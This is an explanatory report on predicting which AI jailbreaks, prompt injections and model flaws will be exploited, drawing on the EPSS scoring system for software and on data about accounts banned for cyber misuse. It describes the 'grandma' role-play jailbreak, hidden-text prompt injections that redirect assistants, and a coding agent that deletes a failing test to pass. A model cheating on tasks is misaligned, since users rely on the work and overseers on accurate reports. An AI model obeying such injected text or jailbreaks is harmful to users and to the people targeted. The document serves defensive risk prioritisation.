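# Predicting which AI jailbreaks and model flaws will be exploited

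## Severity, likelihood and the kinds of AI flaw

A large language model is a program that produces text, and increasingly operates other software, in response to written instructions. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic try to stop their models from helping with certain tasks, such as writing malicious software. They train the models to refuse, and some also run classifiers, separate AI systems that watch for dangerous requests and block them. These safeguards sometimes fail. An AI model flaw is a weakness that lets someone get a deployed model to do what its developer meant to prevent, or that leads the model to do it unprompted.

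Nobody can fix every flaw at once, so it matters which ones attackers will use. Software security has had the same problem for decades, and its public Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit a known software vulnerability in the next 30 days. Before asking whether similar predictions are possible for AI flaws, it helps to separate several ideas that people tend to combine when they call a flaw "serious".

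### Severity, likelihood and expected harm

Severity is how much harm a flaw would cause if someone exploited it. Likelihood is the probability that someone will exploit it within a stated time. Multiplying the two gives expected harm, the average harm over many similar flaws.

Suppose a company learns of two flaws in its model (the figures are invented). The first gets the model to write software that could wreck a mid-sized firm's payroll system, at a cost of $2 million. Few people have both the skill and a reason to use it, so the chance of exploitation in the next 30 days is 1%. The second gets the model to write convincing fake invoices. A successful fraud costs the victim $50,000, and the chance of exploitation in the same period is 60%. The first flaw is forty times as severe, but the second has the higher expected harm, at $30,000 against $20,000.

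The ranking is fragile, though. If the true chance for the payroll flaw is 2% and not 1%, its expected harm doubles to $40,000 and the order flips back. Hardly anyone can tell 1% from 2% by instinct, so most of the difficulty lies in finding the likelihood. (The sum also assumes a single exploitation. A fraudster with a working method would not stop at one invoice.)

*Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines "risk" as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of software vulnerabilities from 0 to 10, but the US standards agency NIST notes in *Vulnerability Metrics* that CVSS is "not a measure of risk".

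How easily a flaw can be exploited is distinct from both its severity and the likelihood that someone will exploit it. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a public list of software vulnerabilities that attackers have already used, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) list. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* separates "exploitable" from "exploited". "Exploitable" refers to how easily an attacker could take advantage of a vulnerability, which depends on factors such as the skill required and whether attack code is public. "Exploited" means that someone has taken advantage of it or tried to, and only exploited vulnerabilities go on the list. An easily exploited flaw may go unused for years if attackers would gain little from it, just as a shed with a broken lock may go unrobbed if it holds nothing valuable.

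Whether a flaw is exploited depends partly on attacker interest, meaning whether real attackers or fraudsters want what it offers and choose it over their other options. Anthropic's draft scale for cyber-related jailbreaks, Cyber Jailbreak Severity, rates what a jailbreak would give an attacker and how easily the attacker could find and use it, but not whether anyone has used it. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026), an essay by a security practitioner, finds the same gap in CVSS and predicts that any severity scale for jailbreaks will have it. The essay adds that the same jailbreak can pose quite different risks, depending on whether the model answers customer questions or has free access to a company's servers.

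### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and misbehaviour

A jailbreak is a way for a user to get past a model's safeguards through prompting. In the "grandma" exploit, a famous and mild example, the user asks the model to play a fond grandmother who recites the forbidden material as a bedtime story. Any harm usually falls on someone outside the conversation, such as the recipient of a scam message the model wrote, who can't know what prompt produced it. Apart from the user, only the company that runs the model (the provider) can see the jailbreak, because it has access to the model's traffic. If the user downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own machine, no provider sees anything.

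In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in material that a model reads, so that the model acts for the outsider against its user. For example, a recipe website could include white text on a white background telling any AI assistant to recommend one brand of cheese. If the assistant obeys, a visitor who asks it to summarise the lasagne recipe also gets an advertisement. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that such text can sit in any web page, email or document that an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) fetches while working, and that the results can include data theft. The outsider never interacts with the model directly, and the victim is usually the user. Anyone can search public web pages for planted text, so people other than the provider can collect evidence of attempts. Finding out whether an assistant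 obeyed requires the records of the company that runs it, and the user may notice nothing.

Sources disagree about how to separate jailbreaks from prompt injections. *SoK* (2026), a survey of injection attacks, defines a jailbreak by its target (the model's safety training) and an injection by its method (attacker text that overrides the instructions of an application or a user). By that definition, a customer who talks a support bot into recommending a competitor has performed an injection, because the bot broke only the shop's rules. So has someone who extracts a confidential system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before a conversation. Anthropic classes system prompt extraction under other types of "jailbreaks" and does not try to prevent it, since it publishes its system prompts. Resilient Cyber, following the security organisation OWASP, treats jailbreaking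 as one form of prompt injection. A count of "injections" from one source may therefore include what another source counts as jailbreaks. For forecasting, the useful distinction is whether the attacker is the user or an outsider, because the two have different motives and leave traces in different places. Under this distinction, the customer with the support bot is using a jailbreak.

Model misbehaviour is harmful or forbidden conduct that no attacker induced. For example, a coding agent asked to fix a program that fails a test might delete the test. In the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the security company Gray Swan, Google's Gemini 4 Neon (released in November 2026) cheated on ordinary tasks in an average of 8.0% of runs across 25 scenarios. The user who relied on the work is generally the first to be harmed, and may be the first to notice if they check it.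 Providers can look for misbehaviour in their traffic, and outside testers can repeat the same task and watch for it without waiting for an attacker to act.

Misbehaviour has no attacker, so its likelihood doesn't depend on attacker interest and is something like the failure rate of a machine. If a model does something harmful once in a million tasks and handles ten million tasks a month, there will be about ten cases a month, and the probability of at least one in 30 days is practically 100%. For misbehaviour, estimating the rate is therefore more useful than estimating that probability, and the same may be true of a jailbreak that thousands of people know.

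All of these count as flaws under the broad definition that *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adopted for a shared reporting system. It covers conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, whether or not anyone meant harm or any harm has occurred. This breadth suits people who collect reports, but a forecaster needs a specific event that either happens by a certain date or does not.

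### What counts as exploitation

That event is exploitation, which means the use of a flaw for a harmful or prohibited purpose outside testing and research. Exploitation "in the wild" means the same thing. Five sorts of case make this definition hard to apply to a provider's logs.

The first is the researcher's test, which is not exploitation, though a researcher can't always be identified from a log entry. The two main software records handle this differently. CISA leaves out security research, scanning and demonstrations of attack code, and requires an actor who intended to succeed. Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* that the EPSS team cannot tell researchers from attackers in its data, but they judged from experience that researchers account for no significant share. That judgment probably does not carry over to jailbreaks, which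 people attempt for sport, for prizes and for academic papers. Gray Swan alone advertises 8.5 million conversations from red teaming, which means attacking a system to test it.

A curious user who tries the grandmother story only to see whether it works has not exploited the flaw in the sense that matters, unlike someone who wants the forbidden material in order to use it. Both may type the same words, so a provider has to look at what else the account did to tell them apart. Outsiders usually cannot see that activity.

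It is harder to decide whether to count refused attempts. Both software records count failed attacks. Jacobs and colleagues include any recorded attempt, even against a machine without the vulnerability, and CISA includes attacks on honeypots, decoy computers that defenders set up to attract intruders. This makes sense if the aim is to learn what attackers want, but it gives odd results for jailbreaks, because the provider can change the safeguards without telling anyone. In June 2026 researchers at Amazon reportedly found a way past the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 model, and Anthropic then trained a new classifier that, by Resilient Cyber's account, blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases. After such a fix, a forecaster who counts only successes should lower the estimate sharply, while one who counts attempts has little reason to lower it, at least until attackers learn that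 the technique no longer works. The word "use" in the definition suggests counting only successes, but refused attempts by threat actors are still good evidence of attacker interest, so a careful record would list them separately.

Successful exploitation may also cause no harm. For example, a swindler might get a model to write a fraudulent email that nobody falls for. This is still exploitation, because the purpose was harmful and the flaw worked. Longpre and colleagues define incidents as real-world events that resulted in harm, loss or policy violations, so whether the email appears on a list of incidents depends on whether the compiler emphasizes harm and loss or policy violations.

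In the last case, the criminal needed no jailbreak because the model simply helped. Under Anthropic's published rules for Fable 5, for example, cyber classifiers let through many requests to list publicly reachable computer systems because defenders do that every day, though some criminals do it too. If the developer never meant to prevent the help, the model has no flaw, and a record of exploited flaws will omit the crime. If the developer did mean to prevent it but a plain request got through, the model has a flaw but the criminal used no jailbreak. Either way, the episode is some evidence that criminals will use jailbreaks less, because those who get what they want by asking have no reason to learn one.

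Each of these decisions changes the estimate a forecaster should give. In another example with invented figures, someone with perfect records sorts 100 published techniques. A technique here means a reusable method rather than a particular prompt.

| Rule for calling a technique "exploited" | Techniques that qualify, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Anyone has tried it, testers included | 90 |
| Someone with a harmful or prohibited purpose has tried it | 40 |
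| Someone with such a purpose has succeeded with it | 15 |
| Someone has suffered harm as a result | 4 |

Two forecasters could give a typical technique a 90% and a 4% chance of exploitation and both be right if they use different rules for what counts as exploitation, so a probability is close to meaningless unless the forecaster states the rule.

### Checking a forecast

Ground truth, also called labels, is the record of which flaws people have exploited. Forecasters need it to build predictions from past cases and to check them against later ones. To create this record, someone must notice the exploitation, identify the flaw behind it and call that flaw by the same name everyone else uses. In software, the CVE system provides the shared name by assigning each known vulnerability a public identifier, and CISA will not add a vulnerability to its list of exploited vulnerabilities without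 one. Reporting of AI flaws is less standardised. Longpre and colleagues compared twelve systems for receiving these reports and found incompatible categories, forms that ranged from 7 to 53 fields, and little sharing between the organisations that ran them.

The base rate is the share of all known flaws that anyone ever exploits. Among the invented techniques above, it is 15% if a technique counts as exploited only when someone succeeds in using it for a harmful or prohibited purpose. For software, Jacobs and colleagues found attack activity against 12,243 of 192,035 published vulnerabilities, or 6.4%, between mid-2016 and the end of 2022. The rate also depends on the time window, and in December 2022 alone they found attack activity against almost 8,000, or about 4%. A forecaster who knows nothing about a particular flaw should start from the base rate for the relevant window. Most of the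 argument over AI flaws arises because nobody outside the providers can calculate that rate.

Coverage and efficiency measure how well a rule for choosing which flaws to fix performs. Suppose a security team fixes 20 of the 100 techniques, and 9 of those 20 are among the 15 that people exploited. Coverage, which statisticians call recall, is the share of exploited flaws that the team picked, 9 out of 15, or 60%. Efficiency, which they call precision, is the share of the team's picks that people exploited, 9 out of 20, or 45%. Raising one tends to lower the other. If the team fixed all 100, coverage would rise to 100%, but efficiency would fall to the base rate of 15%, which is also what the team could expect from picking at random.

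Calibration is agreement between forecast and outcome. If a forecaster is well calibrated, attackers exploit about one in ten of the flaws given a 10% chance. Calibration is separate from the ability to rank flaws. A forecaster could put the 100 techniques in perfect order of danger and still attach probabilities five times too high, or could give every technique the base rate and be perfectly calibrated without helping anybody decide what to fix. The expected-harm sum needs both, because it multiplies by the probability itself. Calibration also takes many cases to check. If a forecaster gives 20 flaws a 10% chance each and attackers exploit none of them, that is only weak evidence of poor calibration, because a forecaster whose probabilities were exactly right would still see this result about one time in eight if the cases were independent.

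It is unclear whether anyone could give a credible probability that a jailbreak will be exploited within 30 days. A forecaster would have to name the technique, define exploitation in advance, have a way to find out whether it happened, and make enough forecasts for others to check whether those given a 10% probability come true about a tenth of the time.

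## Software attack records and the Exploit Prediction Scoring System

In software security, EPSS already publishes a new forecast for each CVE every day, and a month later anyone with the attack records can check it. Version 1 was simple enough to run in a spreadsheet. The main advantage EPSS's developers had was a large record of attacks, and nobody outside the AI providers has one for jailbreaks.

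### Where the attack records come from

Security companies install sensors on their customers' networks, mostly at the edge, where traffic arrives from the public internet. The sensors behind EPSS rely mainly on signatures, which are patterns that analysts write to match what an attempt to exploit a particular vulnerability must look like in network traffic. For example, a web server might crash when somebody submits a login name longer than 4,000 characters. Legitimate users never do this, so a sensor that detects such a request can log the date and the CVE number with little risk of a false alarm.

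For version 3, Jacobs and colleagues used records from Fortinet, AlienVault, the Shadowserver Foundation and GreyNoise. Cisco, F5 and Efflux were also contributing by the time the Cyentia Institute, the research firm that then ran the model, published *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* (2024). The EPSS team reduces these records to a yes or no for each CVE on each day, so one probe in a day counts the same as a million. Between July 2016 and the end of 2022, this produced 6.4 million "yes" entries, which serve as the labels.

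### From attack records to a score

EPSS version 3 uses 1,477 facts about each vulnerability. Some hardly change, such as the vendor, the type of weakness, the components of the CVSS score and phrases like "remote attacker" in the official description. Others can change overnight, such as whether attack code is on GitHub or whether people are discussing the vulnerability on Twitter. Jacobs and colleagues found that published attack code was the most influential group of inputs. The most influential single input was the number of references in the CVE entry, perhaps because it reflects how much attention a vulnerability has had.

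A set of decision trees turns these facts into a probability. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a number. Has anyone published attack code? If so, does it work over the internet? If so, is the vulnerability less than two years old? A single tree makes crude forecasts, so the training program adds trees one at a time, each correcting the errors that remain, and sums their outputs. Version 3 used 65 rounds of this process, called boosting. In a tree, the effect of one fact can depend on others. Attack code probably means more for a flaw in a public web server than for one that requires physical access to the computer, but the formula in version 1 gave it the same weight in both cases.

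Jacobs and colleagues tested version 3 by training it on attacks up to 31 October 2022, scoring every vulnerability as of 1 December, and counting attacks over the following 30 days. Fixing everything with a score of 0.36 or higher gave the best balance of coverage (67.8%) and efficiency (78.5%), and meant fixing 3.5% of all vulnerabilities. The forecasts also matched the outcomes closely at every level of probability. The Brier score (the average squared gap between forecast and outcome) was 0.0162, which they call very low. A low score is less impressive here because attackers use so few vulnerabilities in any one month. Forecasting the base rate of about 4% for every vulnerability would have scored roughly 0.04.

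The team updates the scores daily with new data. It chose a 30-day prediction window because most large companies install patches in cycles of about that length.

### From version 1 to version 5

*Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2019) presented the first version of EPSS, which estimated the chance that a flaw would be exploited in the first twelve months after disclosure. Version 2 shortened the forecast to 30 days after practitioners complained that a yearlong forecast was little help in deciding what to patch this month. It also moved the calculation from the user's spreadsheet to a central system. As a result, a flaw without a CVE number no longer gets a score, whereas anyone could have used version 1 to score a private flaw.

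| Version | First scores | Main changes | Precision-recall area | Test period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | January 2021 | 16 inputs, simple formula, 12-month window | 0.300 | December 2022 |
| 2 | February 2022 | 1,164 inputs, boosted trees, 30-day window | 0.429 | December 2022 |
| 3 | March 2023 | 1,477 inputs, more attack records | 0.779 | December 2022 |
| 4 | March 2025 | Attack records from malware and from individual computers | 0.514 | May 2026 |
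| 5 | June 2026 | Better detection of published attack code, better calibration | 0.633 | May 2026 |

The scores for versions 4 and 5 come from *EPSS V5 Is Here*, an announcement by Empirical Security, the company that now maintains the model. The company describes its measure only as one that rewards a model for ranking exploited vulnerabilities above harmless ones, and says a random guess would score about 0.025. Both details are consistent with the area under the precision-recall curve, which Jacobs and colleagues used for the earlier versions.

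The area can be approximated by sorting all the vulnerabilities from highest score to lowest, measuring the efficiency of the list down to each exploited one, and averaging the results. If only the first and fourth vulnerabilities in a list were exploited, the efficiencies are 1 out of 1 and 2 out of 4, and the average is 0.75. A perfect ranking scores 1.

In a long, randomly ordered list of vulnerabilities, the exploited share stays close to the base rate however far down one goes. A random score of 0.025 therefore means that about 2.5% of vulnerabilities were attacked in the test period, or roughly 8,000 of the 318,000 that version 5 scores. Simple accuracy would be a useless measure here, because a model that predicted no attacks would be right 97.5% of the time.

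Version 5's lead over version 4 comes from a fair comparison, because Empirical Security tested both on the same data, but the company was evaluating its own work and sells services built on EPSS. The table does not show that version 3 was better than version 5, because the area depends on the base rate and on which attacks the sensors record, and both changed between 2022 and 2026. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* reports only that version 3 had become slightly less accurate over its two years in use.

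### Severity cut-offs and likelihood cut-offs

A hypothetical example shows how useful such a ranking is. A company has 1,000 vulnerabilities in its systems, and attackers will exploit 25 of them in the next month, a base rate of 2.5%.

| Rule | Vulnerabilities to fix | Exploited ones among them | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of 7 or higher | 500 | 19 | 76% | 3.8% |
| The 60 most severe | 60 | 3 | 12% | 5% |
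| Likelihood of 10% or higher | 60 | 19 | 76% | 32% |
| Any 60 at random | 60 | 1 or 2 | about 6% | about 2.5% |

The likelihood rule catches as many exploited vulnerabilities as the first severity rule with about an eighth of the work. It also misses six, and the table doesn't show how much damage those six will do. A company that cares about expected harm would still want to know the severity of the vulnerabilities just below the cut-off.

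The proportions are close to real ones. When Empirical Security released EPSS version 4, it reported that fixing every CVE with a CVSS score of 7 or higher meant fixing 50.7% of all CVEs and covered 74.6% of those attacked in the next 30 days. A company using EPSS could get the same coverage by fixing 6% of CVEs.

EPSS did less well in a stricter test by outsiders. Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, looked up the EPSS version 4 scores of 38,368 vulnerabilities from 2025, each 30 days after publication. They selected the top 5% by EPSS and the top 5% by CVSS, then counted how many of the vulnerabilities that CISA added to its KEV list over the next 180 days were in each selection. The EPSS selection included 16 of 40, and the CVSS selection included 5. For the first quarter of 2026, the selections included 3 and 4 of 11, respectively, a difference too small to be meaningful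 (breaking ties between equal CVSS scores differently could reverse it). In both periods, more than half of the listed vulnerabilities were in neither selection. The test is hard partly because it excludes vulnerabilities CISA had already listed by day 30, which removes the most obvious cases.

### Attacks that nobody recorded

Jacobs and colleagues warn that signature-based sensors cannot detect an attack until someone has written a signature for it, and that sensors at the edge of company networks detect attacks over the internet much better than attacks on medical devices, factory equipment or cars. For example, a thief can exploit one CVE in the remote keyless entry system of certain cars without sending any traffic through a corporate firewall.

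In 2024 the Cyentia Institute checked the 1,117 vulnerabilities then on CISA's KEV list and found that the EPSS partners had recorded attacks on only 705 of them. CISA had evidence of attacks on the other 412 (37%) that the partners' sensors lacked. Empirical Security says in *Empirical Foundation* that it has seen attacks on more than 18,000 CVEs and that even this understates the total.

A "no" in the EPSS labels means that no contributing sensor recorded an attack. An EPSS score is, strictly, the probability that the contributors will record an attempt, so it can change when the contributors change. After version 4 added malware records, the number of vulnerabilities above a given score changed. In *EPSS*, a post on choosing thresholds, Empirical Security attributes this to the new data and says it was not deliberate.

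### Scores that rise late

A forecast is most useful before the attacks start, but two studies suggest that EPSS scores often move too late. In *EPSS Score Is Predictive, but Late*, Netzer (2026) followed 22 of the 122 vulnerabilities that CISA listed between October 2025 and March 2026. The median movement in the EPSS score was 121 times larger after listing than before. All 22 scores rose on the second day after listing, and that day accounted for 54% of all movement in the sample. Only one score, for a flaw in a Hewlett Packard Enterprise product, rose strongly before listing. In *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, which included earlier listings, Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025) found that fewer than 20% of vulnerabilities had ever had an EPSS score above 50% before CISA listed them.

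Netzer works for Nucleus Security, which sells a competing signal, and the study does not explain how she chose the 22. The figure of 121 looks dramatic because it is a ratio to a movement close to zero. Part of the jump may come from KEV listing itself, which version 3 used as an input and version 4 may have kept. Koscinski and colleagues also set a high bar, since a well-calibrated forecaster of rare events will seldom give a probability above 50%. A company that can fix only the top 5% of its vulnerabilities needs them ranked correctly, whatever their absolute scores.

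Some scores do rise in time. Martinuz and Ceravolo found that the score for CVE-2025-68613 rose from 3.5% a week after publication to 63.8% at 30 days, more than seven weeks before CISA listed it. The listing date does not show when the attacks began, so even this rise may have come too late. Together, the studies suggest that EPSS is good at sorting vulnerabilities that are already attracting attention but weak at spotting those that are not.

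### Attacks that are brief and narrow

Attack records show that attackers use most exploited vulnerabilities against a small share of organisations, and often only intermittently. Half of the exploited CVEs that the Cyentia Institute studied never reached more than 0.02% of the 100,000 or more organisations with sensors, and fewer than 5% reached one organisation in ten. About half had been attacked within the previous week, while a quarter had not been attacked for over a year. In any given month, 30% to 40% of previously exploited vulnerabilities had no recorded attacks.

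A score of 60% therefore means there is a 60% chance that at least one sensor will record an attempt. The chance that a particular hospital will be targeted may be much lower. An EPSS for jailbreaks would have the same issue, since it can be nearly certain that someone will use a technique for harm even when the chance that any one user will do so, or that any one person will be a victim, is tiny.

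### KEV lists and NIST's correction

Known exploited vulnerabilities (KEV) lists contain flaws that attackers have already used. CISA's list had 1,228 entries in December 2024, about 0.5% of all CVEs, and entries normally stay on it permanently, even if the attacks stop. CISA lists only vulnerabilities that have a CVE number and a known remedy and that matter to the US government or critical infrastructure. Security companies keep broader lists.

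Apart from the KEV input, the EPSS team keeps a vulnerability's history of attacks out of the model. When the team included it, the model gave low scores to everything without recorded attacks, which defeats the purpose of a warning system. As a result of leaving it out, scores are too low for vulnerabilities that attackers have already used, so the team tells users to let evidence of exploitation override the score.

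Mell and Spring (2025), in *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a paper from NIST, proposed a way to repair this. Their formula uses old EPSS scores to estimate the probability that someone has already exploited a vulnerability:

LEV ≥ 1 − (1 − w₁p₁) × (1 − w₂p₂) × … × (1 − wₙpₙ)

Here p₁ is the EPSS score on the day EPSS first scored the vulnerability, p₂ is the score 30 days later, and so on up to today. The weight w is 1 for every full 30-day window and, for the unfinished last window, the fraction of the 30 days that has passed. Each bracket is the chance that the vulnerability was not exploited in that window, so their product is the chance that it was never exploited. Subtracting that from 1 gives the chance that it was exploited at least once. Three full windows with scores of 10%, 20% and 10% give 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 35%. Mell and Spring's example is a flaw in the WordPress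 plugin SupportCandy. Its score never rose above 16% in 20 windows, but the formula gives a 70% chance of past exploitation.

Mell and Spring suggest ranking each vulnerability by the highest of its EPSS score, its LEV figure and, if it is on a KEV list, 100%. Adding up the LEV figures of all vulnerabilities gives an estimate of how many a complete KEV list should contain. LEV cannot replace a KEV list, because even a LEV cut-off as low as 10% picked out no more than 60% of the vulnerabilities on CISA's list.

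Mell and Spring use the "≥" sign because they regard the result as a minimum, arguing that EPSS scores are too low for vulnerabilities with a history of attacks. But the result could easily be too high. If the scores are right on average and too low for those vulnerabilities, they must be too high for the ones attackers have left alone, and the formula multiplies chances for a vulnerability that has not yet been attacked. Small errors also compound. A score of 2% in every window for three years gives a 52% chance of past exploitation, but a true figure of 1% would give 30%. Applied to all CVEs back to 1980, the formula implies that attackers have exploited 14.6% of them, more than twice the 6% that the sensors had recorded. Mell and Spring attribute the gap to the poorer quality of older scores, say that the formula's margin of error is unknown, and ask companies for the data to measure it.

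### AI software that already has CVE numbers

EPSS already covers some flaws in AI products, because it scores every published CVE. CVE-2025-68613, the vulnerability whose score climbed to 63.8%, is in n8n, a program for connecting online services and building AI agents. It let a logged-in user run commands on the machine that hosted n8n. The flaw is in ordinary code and would be just as dangerous with no AI model connected. Attacks on it travel over the network to a known kind of server, so sensors can recognize them.

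Prompt injections sometimes get CVE numbers too. In 2025 Microsoft assigned CVE-2025-32711 to a flaw in its Copilot assistant that let an outsider make the assistant leak a user's data by sending that user an email with hidden instructions. EPSS scores it like any other CVE, but the score is less informative because the attack arrives as an email written in plain English. A signature written for one email would probably miss the next, so a lack of recorded attacks is weak evidence that none occurred.

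The existing system therefore does not need replacing for software around a model. The difficulty is with flaws in the model's own behavior, which almost never get a CVE number.

### Five conditions that make EPSS possible

EPSS needs a list of flaws that includes unexploited ones, both to calculate a base rate and to train the model. Each flaw needs a stable identifier so that an attack in Fortinet's logs can be matched with exploit code on GitHub. Attacks also have to leave a recognisable trace that someone other than the vendor can see, because vendors have reasons to keep quiet about attacks on their products. Finally, EPSS needs many outcomes that arrive quickly. Version 4 drew on attacks against about 12,000 CVEs a month, and the Cyentia Institute found that half of all exploited vulnerabilities are first attacked within 139 days of publication.

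| Condition | Software with CVE numbers | Jailbreaks | Prompt injection | Model misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of flaws | Yes, over 318,000 | No shared list, and many circulate privately | No shared list, apart from a few product flaws with CVE numbers | Only the scenarios that testers think of |
| Stable identity | Yes | Weak | Weak, unless the flaw belongs to one product | Fair, if testers fix the task and the model version |
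| Recognisable trace | Usually, in network traffic | Poor, because the attack is ordinary language | Planted text is visible, but the model's response often isn't | Often, in the log of what the agent did |
| Independent observers | Yes, security companies | Almost none | For planted text on public pages | Yes in tests, and users in daily work |
| Many quick outcomes | Yes, thousands a month | Perhaps, inside providers | Perhaps for attempts, few known successes | Yes in tests |

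Jailbreaks are the hardest to identify by pattern, because they only have to persuade the model and the same story can be worded in endless ways. A software exploit has to trigger a specific mechanism, so a pattern such as a 4,000-character login name can identify it. Providers can train classifiers to judge what a conversation is about, but classifiers make mistakes that the login name pattern does not.

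A provider could meet several of the conditions for its own model by keeping a private list of techniques, searching its traffic for them and counting the results every month. It still couldn't serve as an independent observer. Since 2008, Microsoft has rated how likely attackers are to exploit flaws in its products, and Jacobs and colleagues cite studies that found the ratings to be weak predictors. Outsiders couldn't run such a study on a provider's private ratings of jailbreaks of its model.

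Model misbehaviour is easier to predict than one might expect, because testers can produce the outcomes themselves instead of waiting for attackers. The main doubt is whether the tests resemble real use.

### What counts as the same jailbreak

Several of the other conditions depend on deciding what counts as the same flaw, which is harder for jailbreaks than for software. At least three different things could reasonably be given the identifying number.

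The exact prompt is the easiest unit to define, but if a user changes the grandmother in a prompt to an uncle, the result counts as a new flaw with no history, even though the trick is the same. Nearly every entry on a list of exact prompts would be used by one person and never again, so a forecast about any of them would be useless.

Numbering the technique solves this, since "role-play as a fond relative" covers the grandmother, the uncle and any other relative. But someone then has to decide where a technique ends, and that decision changes the forecast. Suppose criminals have used 12 of 1,000 jailbreak prompts, a base rate of 1.2%. If one analyst sorts the prompts into 40 techniques and the 12 belong to 8 of them, the base rate is 20%. If another sorts them into 5 broad families and each includes at least one of the 12, the base rate is 100%. At that broadest level the forecast is certain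 to come true, but "someone will misuse role-play this month" doesn't identify anything a provider could fix.

The third candidate is a technique used on a particular version of a particular model. This is closest to software, where a CVE entry names the affected product and usually its versions. It is also the most useful to a defender, because a technique that works on one company's model may fail on another's. However, a hosted model's version number doesn't cover the filters and hidden instructions around the model, which the provider can change at any time without an announcement.

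Attackers usually keep exploiting a software vulnerability after the company releases a patch, because unpatched copies survive for years. According to the Cyentia Institute, 38% of recorded exploitation attempts target vulnerabilities more than ten years old. Customers don't hold old copies of a hosted model, so when the provider changes a filter, the change affects everyone at once and can make a technique useless overnight. Predicting whether someone will exploit a technique within 30 days therefore partly depends on predicting what the provider will do, and outsiders have little to base that on.

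It isn't clear whether a flaw's record should be closed after a change like Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5. If it is closed, the next slight variation that gets through needs a new number, and the list fills up with flaws that lasted a few weeks and have no outcomes to learn from. If it stays open, its history combines attacks on two different systems, and the heavy use from before the change will make the technique look more dangerous than it now is.

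A reasonable compromise would be to number each technique and attach a dated record of which models it works on. EPSS already does something similar for software, where each vulnerability has a fixed identifier and the inputs to its score can change daily. Outsiders with ordinary paid access could do much of the retesting, but they would have to repeat it often, and some providers might ban their accounts for it. They would still need an authority to decide whether two prompts use the same technique, as the organisations that assign CVE numbers decide whether two reports describe the same software vulnerability.

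Open-weight models avoid the problem of silent changes, because a downloaded file stays the same and a technique that works on it today will work next year. But no provider can see how people use these models, so a forecaster would have a stable list of flaws and almost no record of how people exploited them.

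## Provider data on accounts banned for misuse

Some providers publish figures on the accounts they ban, which are the nearest public equivalent to the attack records behind EPSS. The most detailed figures come from *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026.

### How Anthropic chose and classified the accounts

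Automated safeguards and Anthropic's threat investigators found the accounts. The investigators also get leads from enforcement staff, partner organisations and public sources, according to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page. Guru and colleagues kept only the investigated and banned accounts that had enough detail to classify. They summarised what each account did, listed the attack methods in the summaries, and matched each method to an entry in ATT&CK, a public catalogue kept by the US non-profit MITRE. ATT&CK's entries, called "techniques", are ways of attacking computer systems, such as stealing passwords from memory, not ways of getting past a model's safeguards. ATT&CK groups them under 14 "tactics", the goals an attacker pursues at each stage.

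The result was 13,873 observations covering 482 attack methods and all 14 tactics. That is about 17 observations per account, and the median account used 16 different methods, so an observation appears to mean that an account used a method at least once. If so, an account that asked for one piece of malware counts the same as an account that asked for five hundred.

| What people used Claude for | Share of the 832 accounts |
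|---|---|
| Evading defences, by any method | 84.4% |
| Writing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised computer | 55.9% |
| Disabling or weakening security tools | 54.9% |
| Hiding malicious code inside legitimate processes | 30.3% |
| Moving through a network after breaking in ("lateral movement") | 6.5% |

Most of this misuse is preparation for attacks. Four tactics that come late in an attack (lateral movement, gaining higher privileges, getting stolen data out, and causing damage) together made up only 8.7% of observations.

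The table is useful evidence of attacker interest. Other things equal, a jailbreak that gets a model to write malware has more potential users among the banned users than one that gets it to move through a network (lateral movement). But people ask for what they expect to get, so lateral movement may be rare because few of these users had broken into a network, because Claude did it badly, or because Claude refused.

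### A score that adds where risk formulas multiply

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, the AI Risk Enablement Score. Guru and colleagues build it from three parts:

- Threat (0 to 35 points) covers how clear the person's malicious intent is, how skilled they are, what intelligence exists on them and how they try to avoid detection. Claude itself grades the skill, from the person's prompts and use of tools.
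- Vulnerability (0 to 35) covers how far the model could help with the harm and how risky the interface is. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the programming interface earn more points than the chat window because they can automate actions.
- Impact (0 to 30) covers actual or potential consequences, as judged by safety classifiers and investigators.

The traditional cyber security formula calculates risk by multiplying threat, vulnerability and impact, so the risk is zero if any of them is zero. This makes sense for predicting whether an attack will succeed, because an attack that lacks any of the three fails. Guru and colleagues wanted to know which accounts deserve defenders' attention, and for that purpose a zero in one factor can hide too much about the others. Three invented accounts illustrate this.

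| Account | Threat | Vulnerability | Impact | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice who stumbles on a self-spreading attack program | 0 | 30 | 20 | 50 | 0 |
| Criminal with finished malware and no known victim | 30 | 30 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Petty thief with one victim | 15 | 15 | 10 | 40 | 2,250 |

Multiplying ranks the thief first and ignores the other two, while adding ranks the thief last. Anthropic would surely want to hear about all three. Guru and colleagues say that, as a result of this choice, the scores are "not predictions of whether an attack will be successful".

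The score can't be used as a likelihood in the expected-harm sum, because nobody knows what share of accounts scoring 60 went on to rob or harm anyone. An account scoring 60 is also not necessarily twice as dangerous as one scoring 30. Checking how scores relate to harm would be hard even for Anthropic, because it can't see what a person does after a ban, and the ban may itself prevent the attack.

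### The rise from 33% to 56%

Guru and colleagues sort the scores into low, medium, high and critical. The share of accounts scoring medium or above rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. They take this as a sign that AI is helping attackers run more sophisticated operations more easily.

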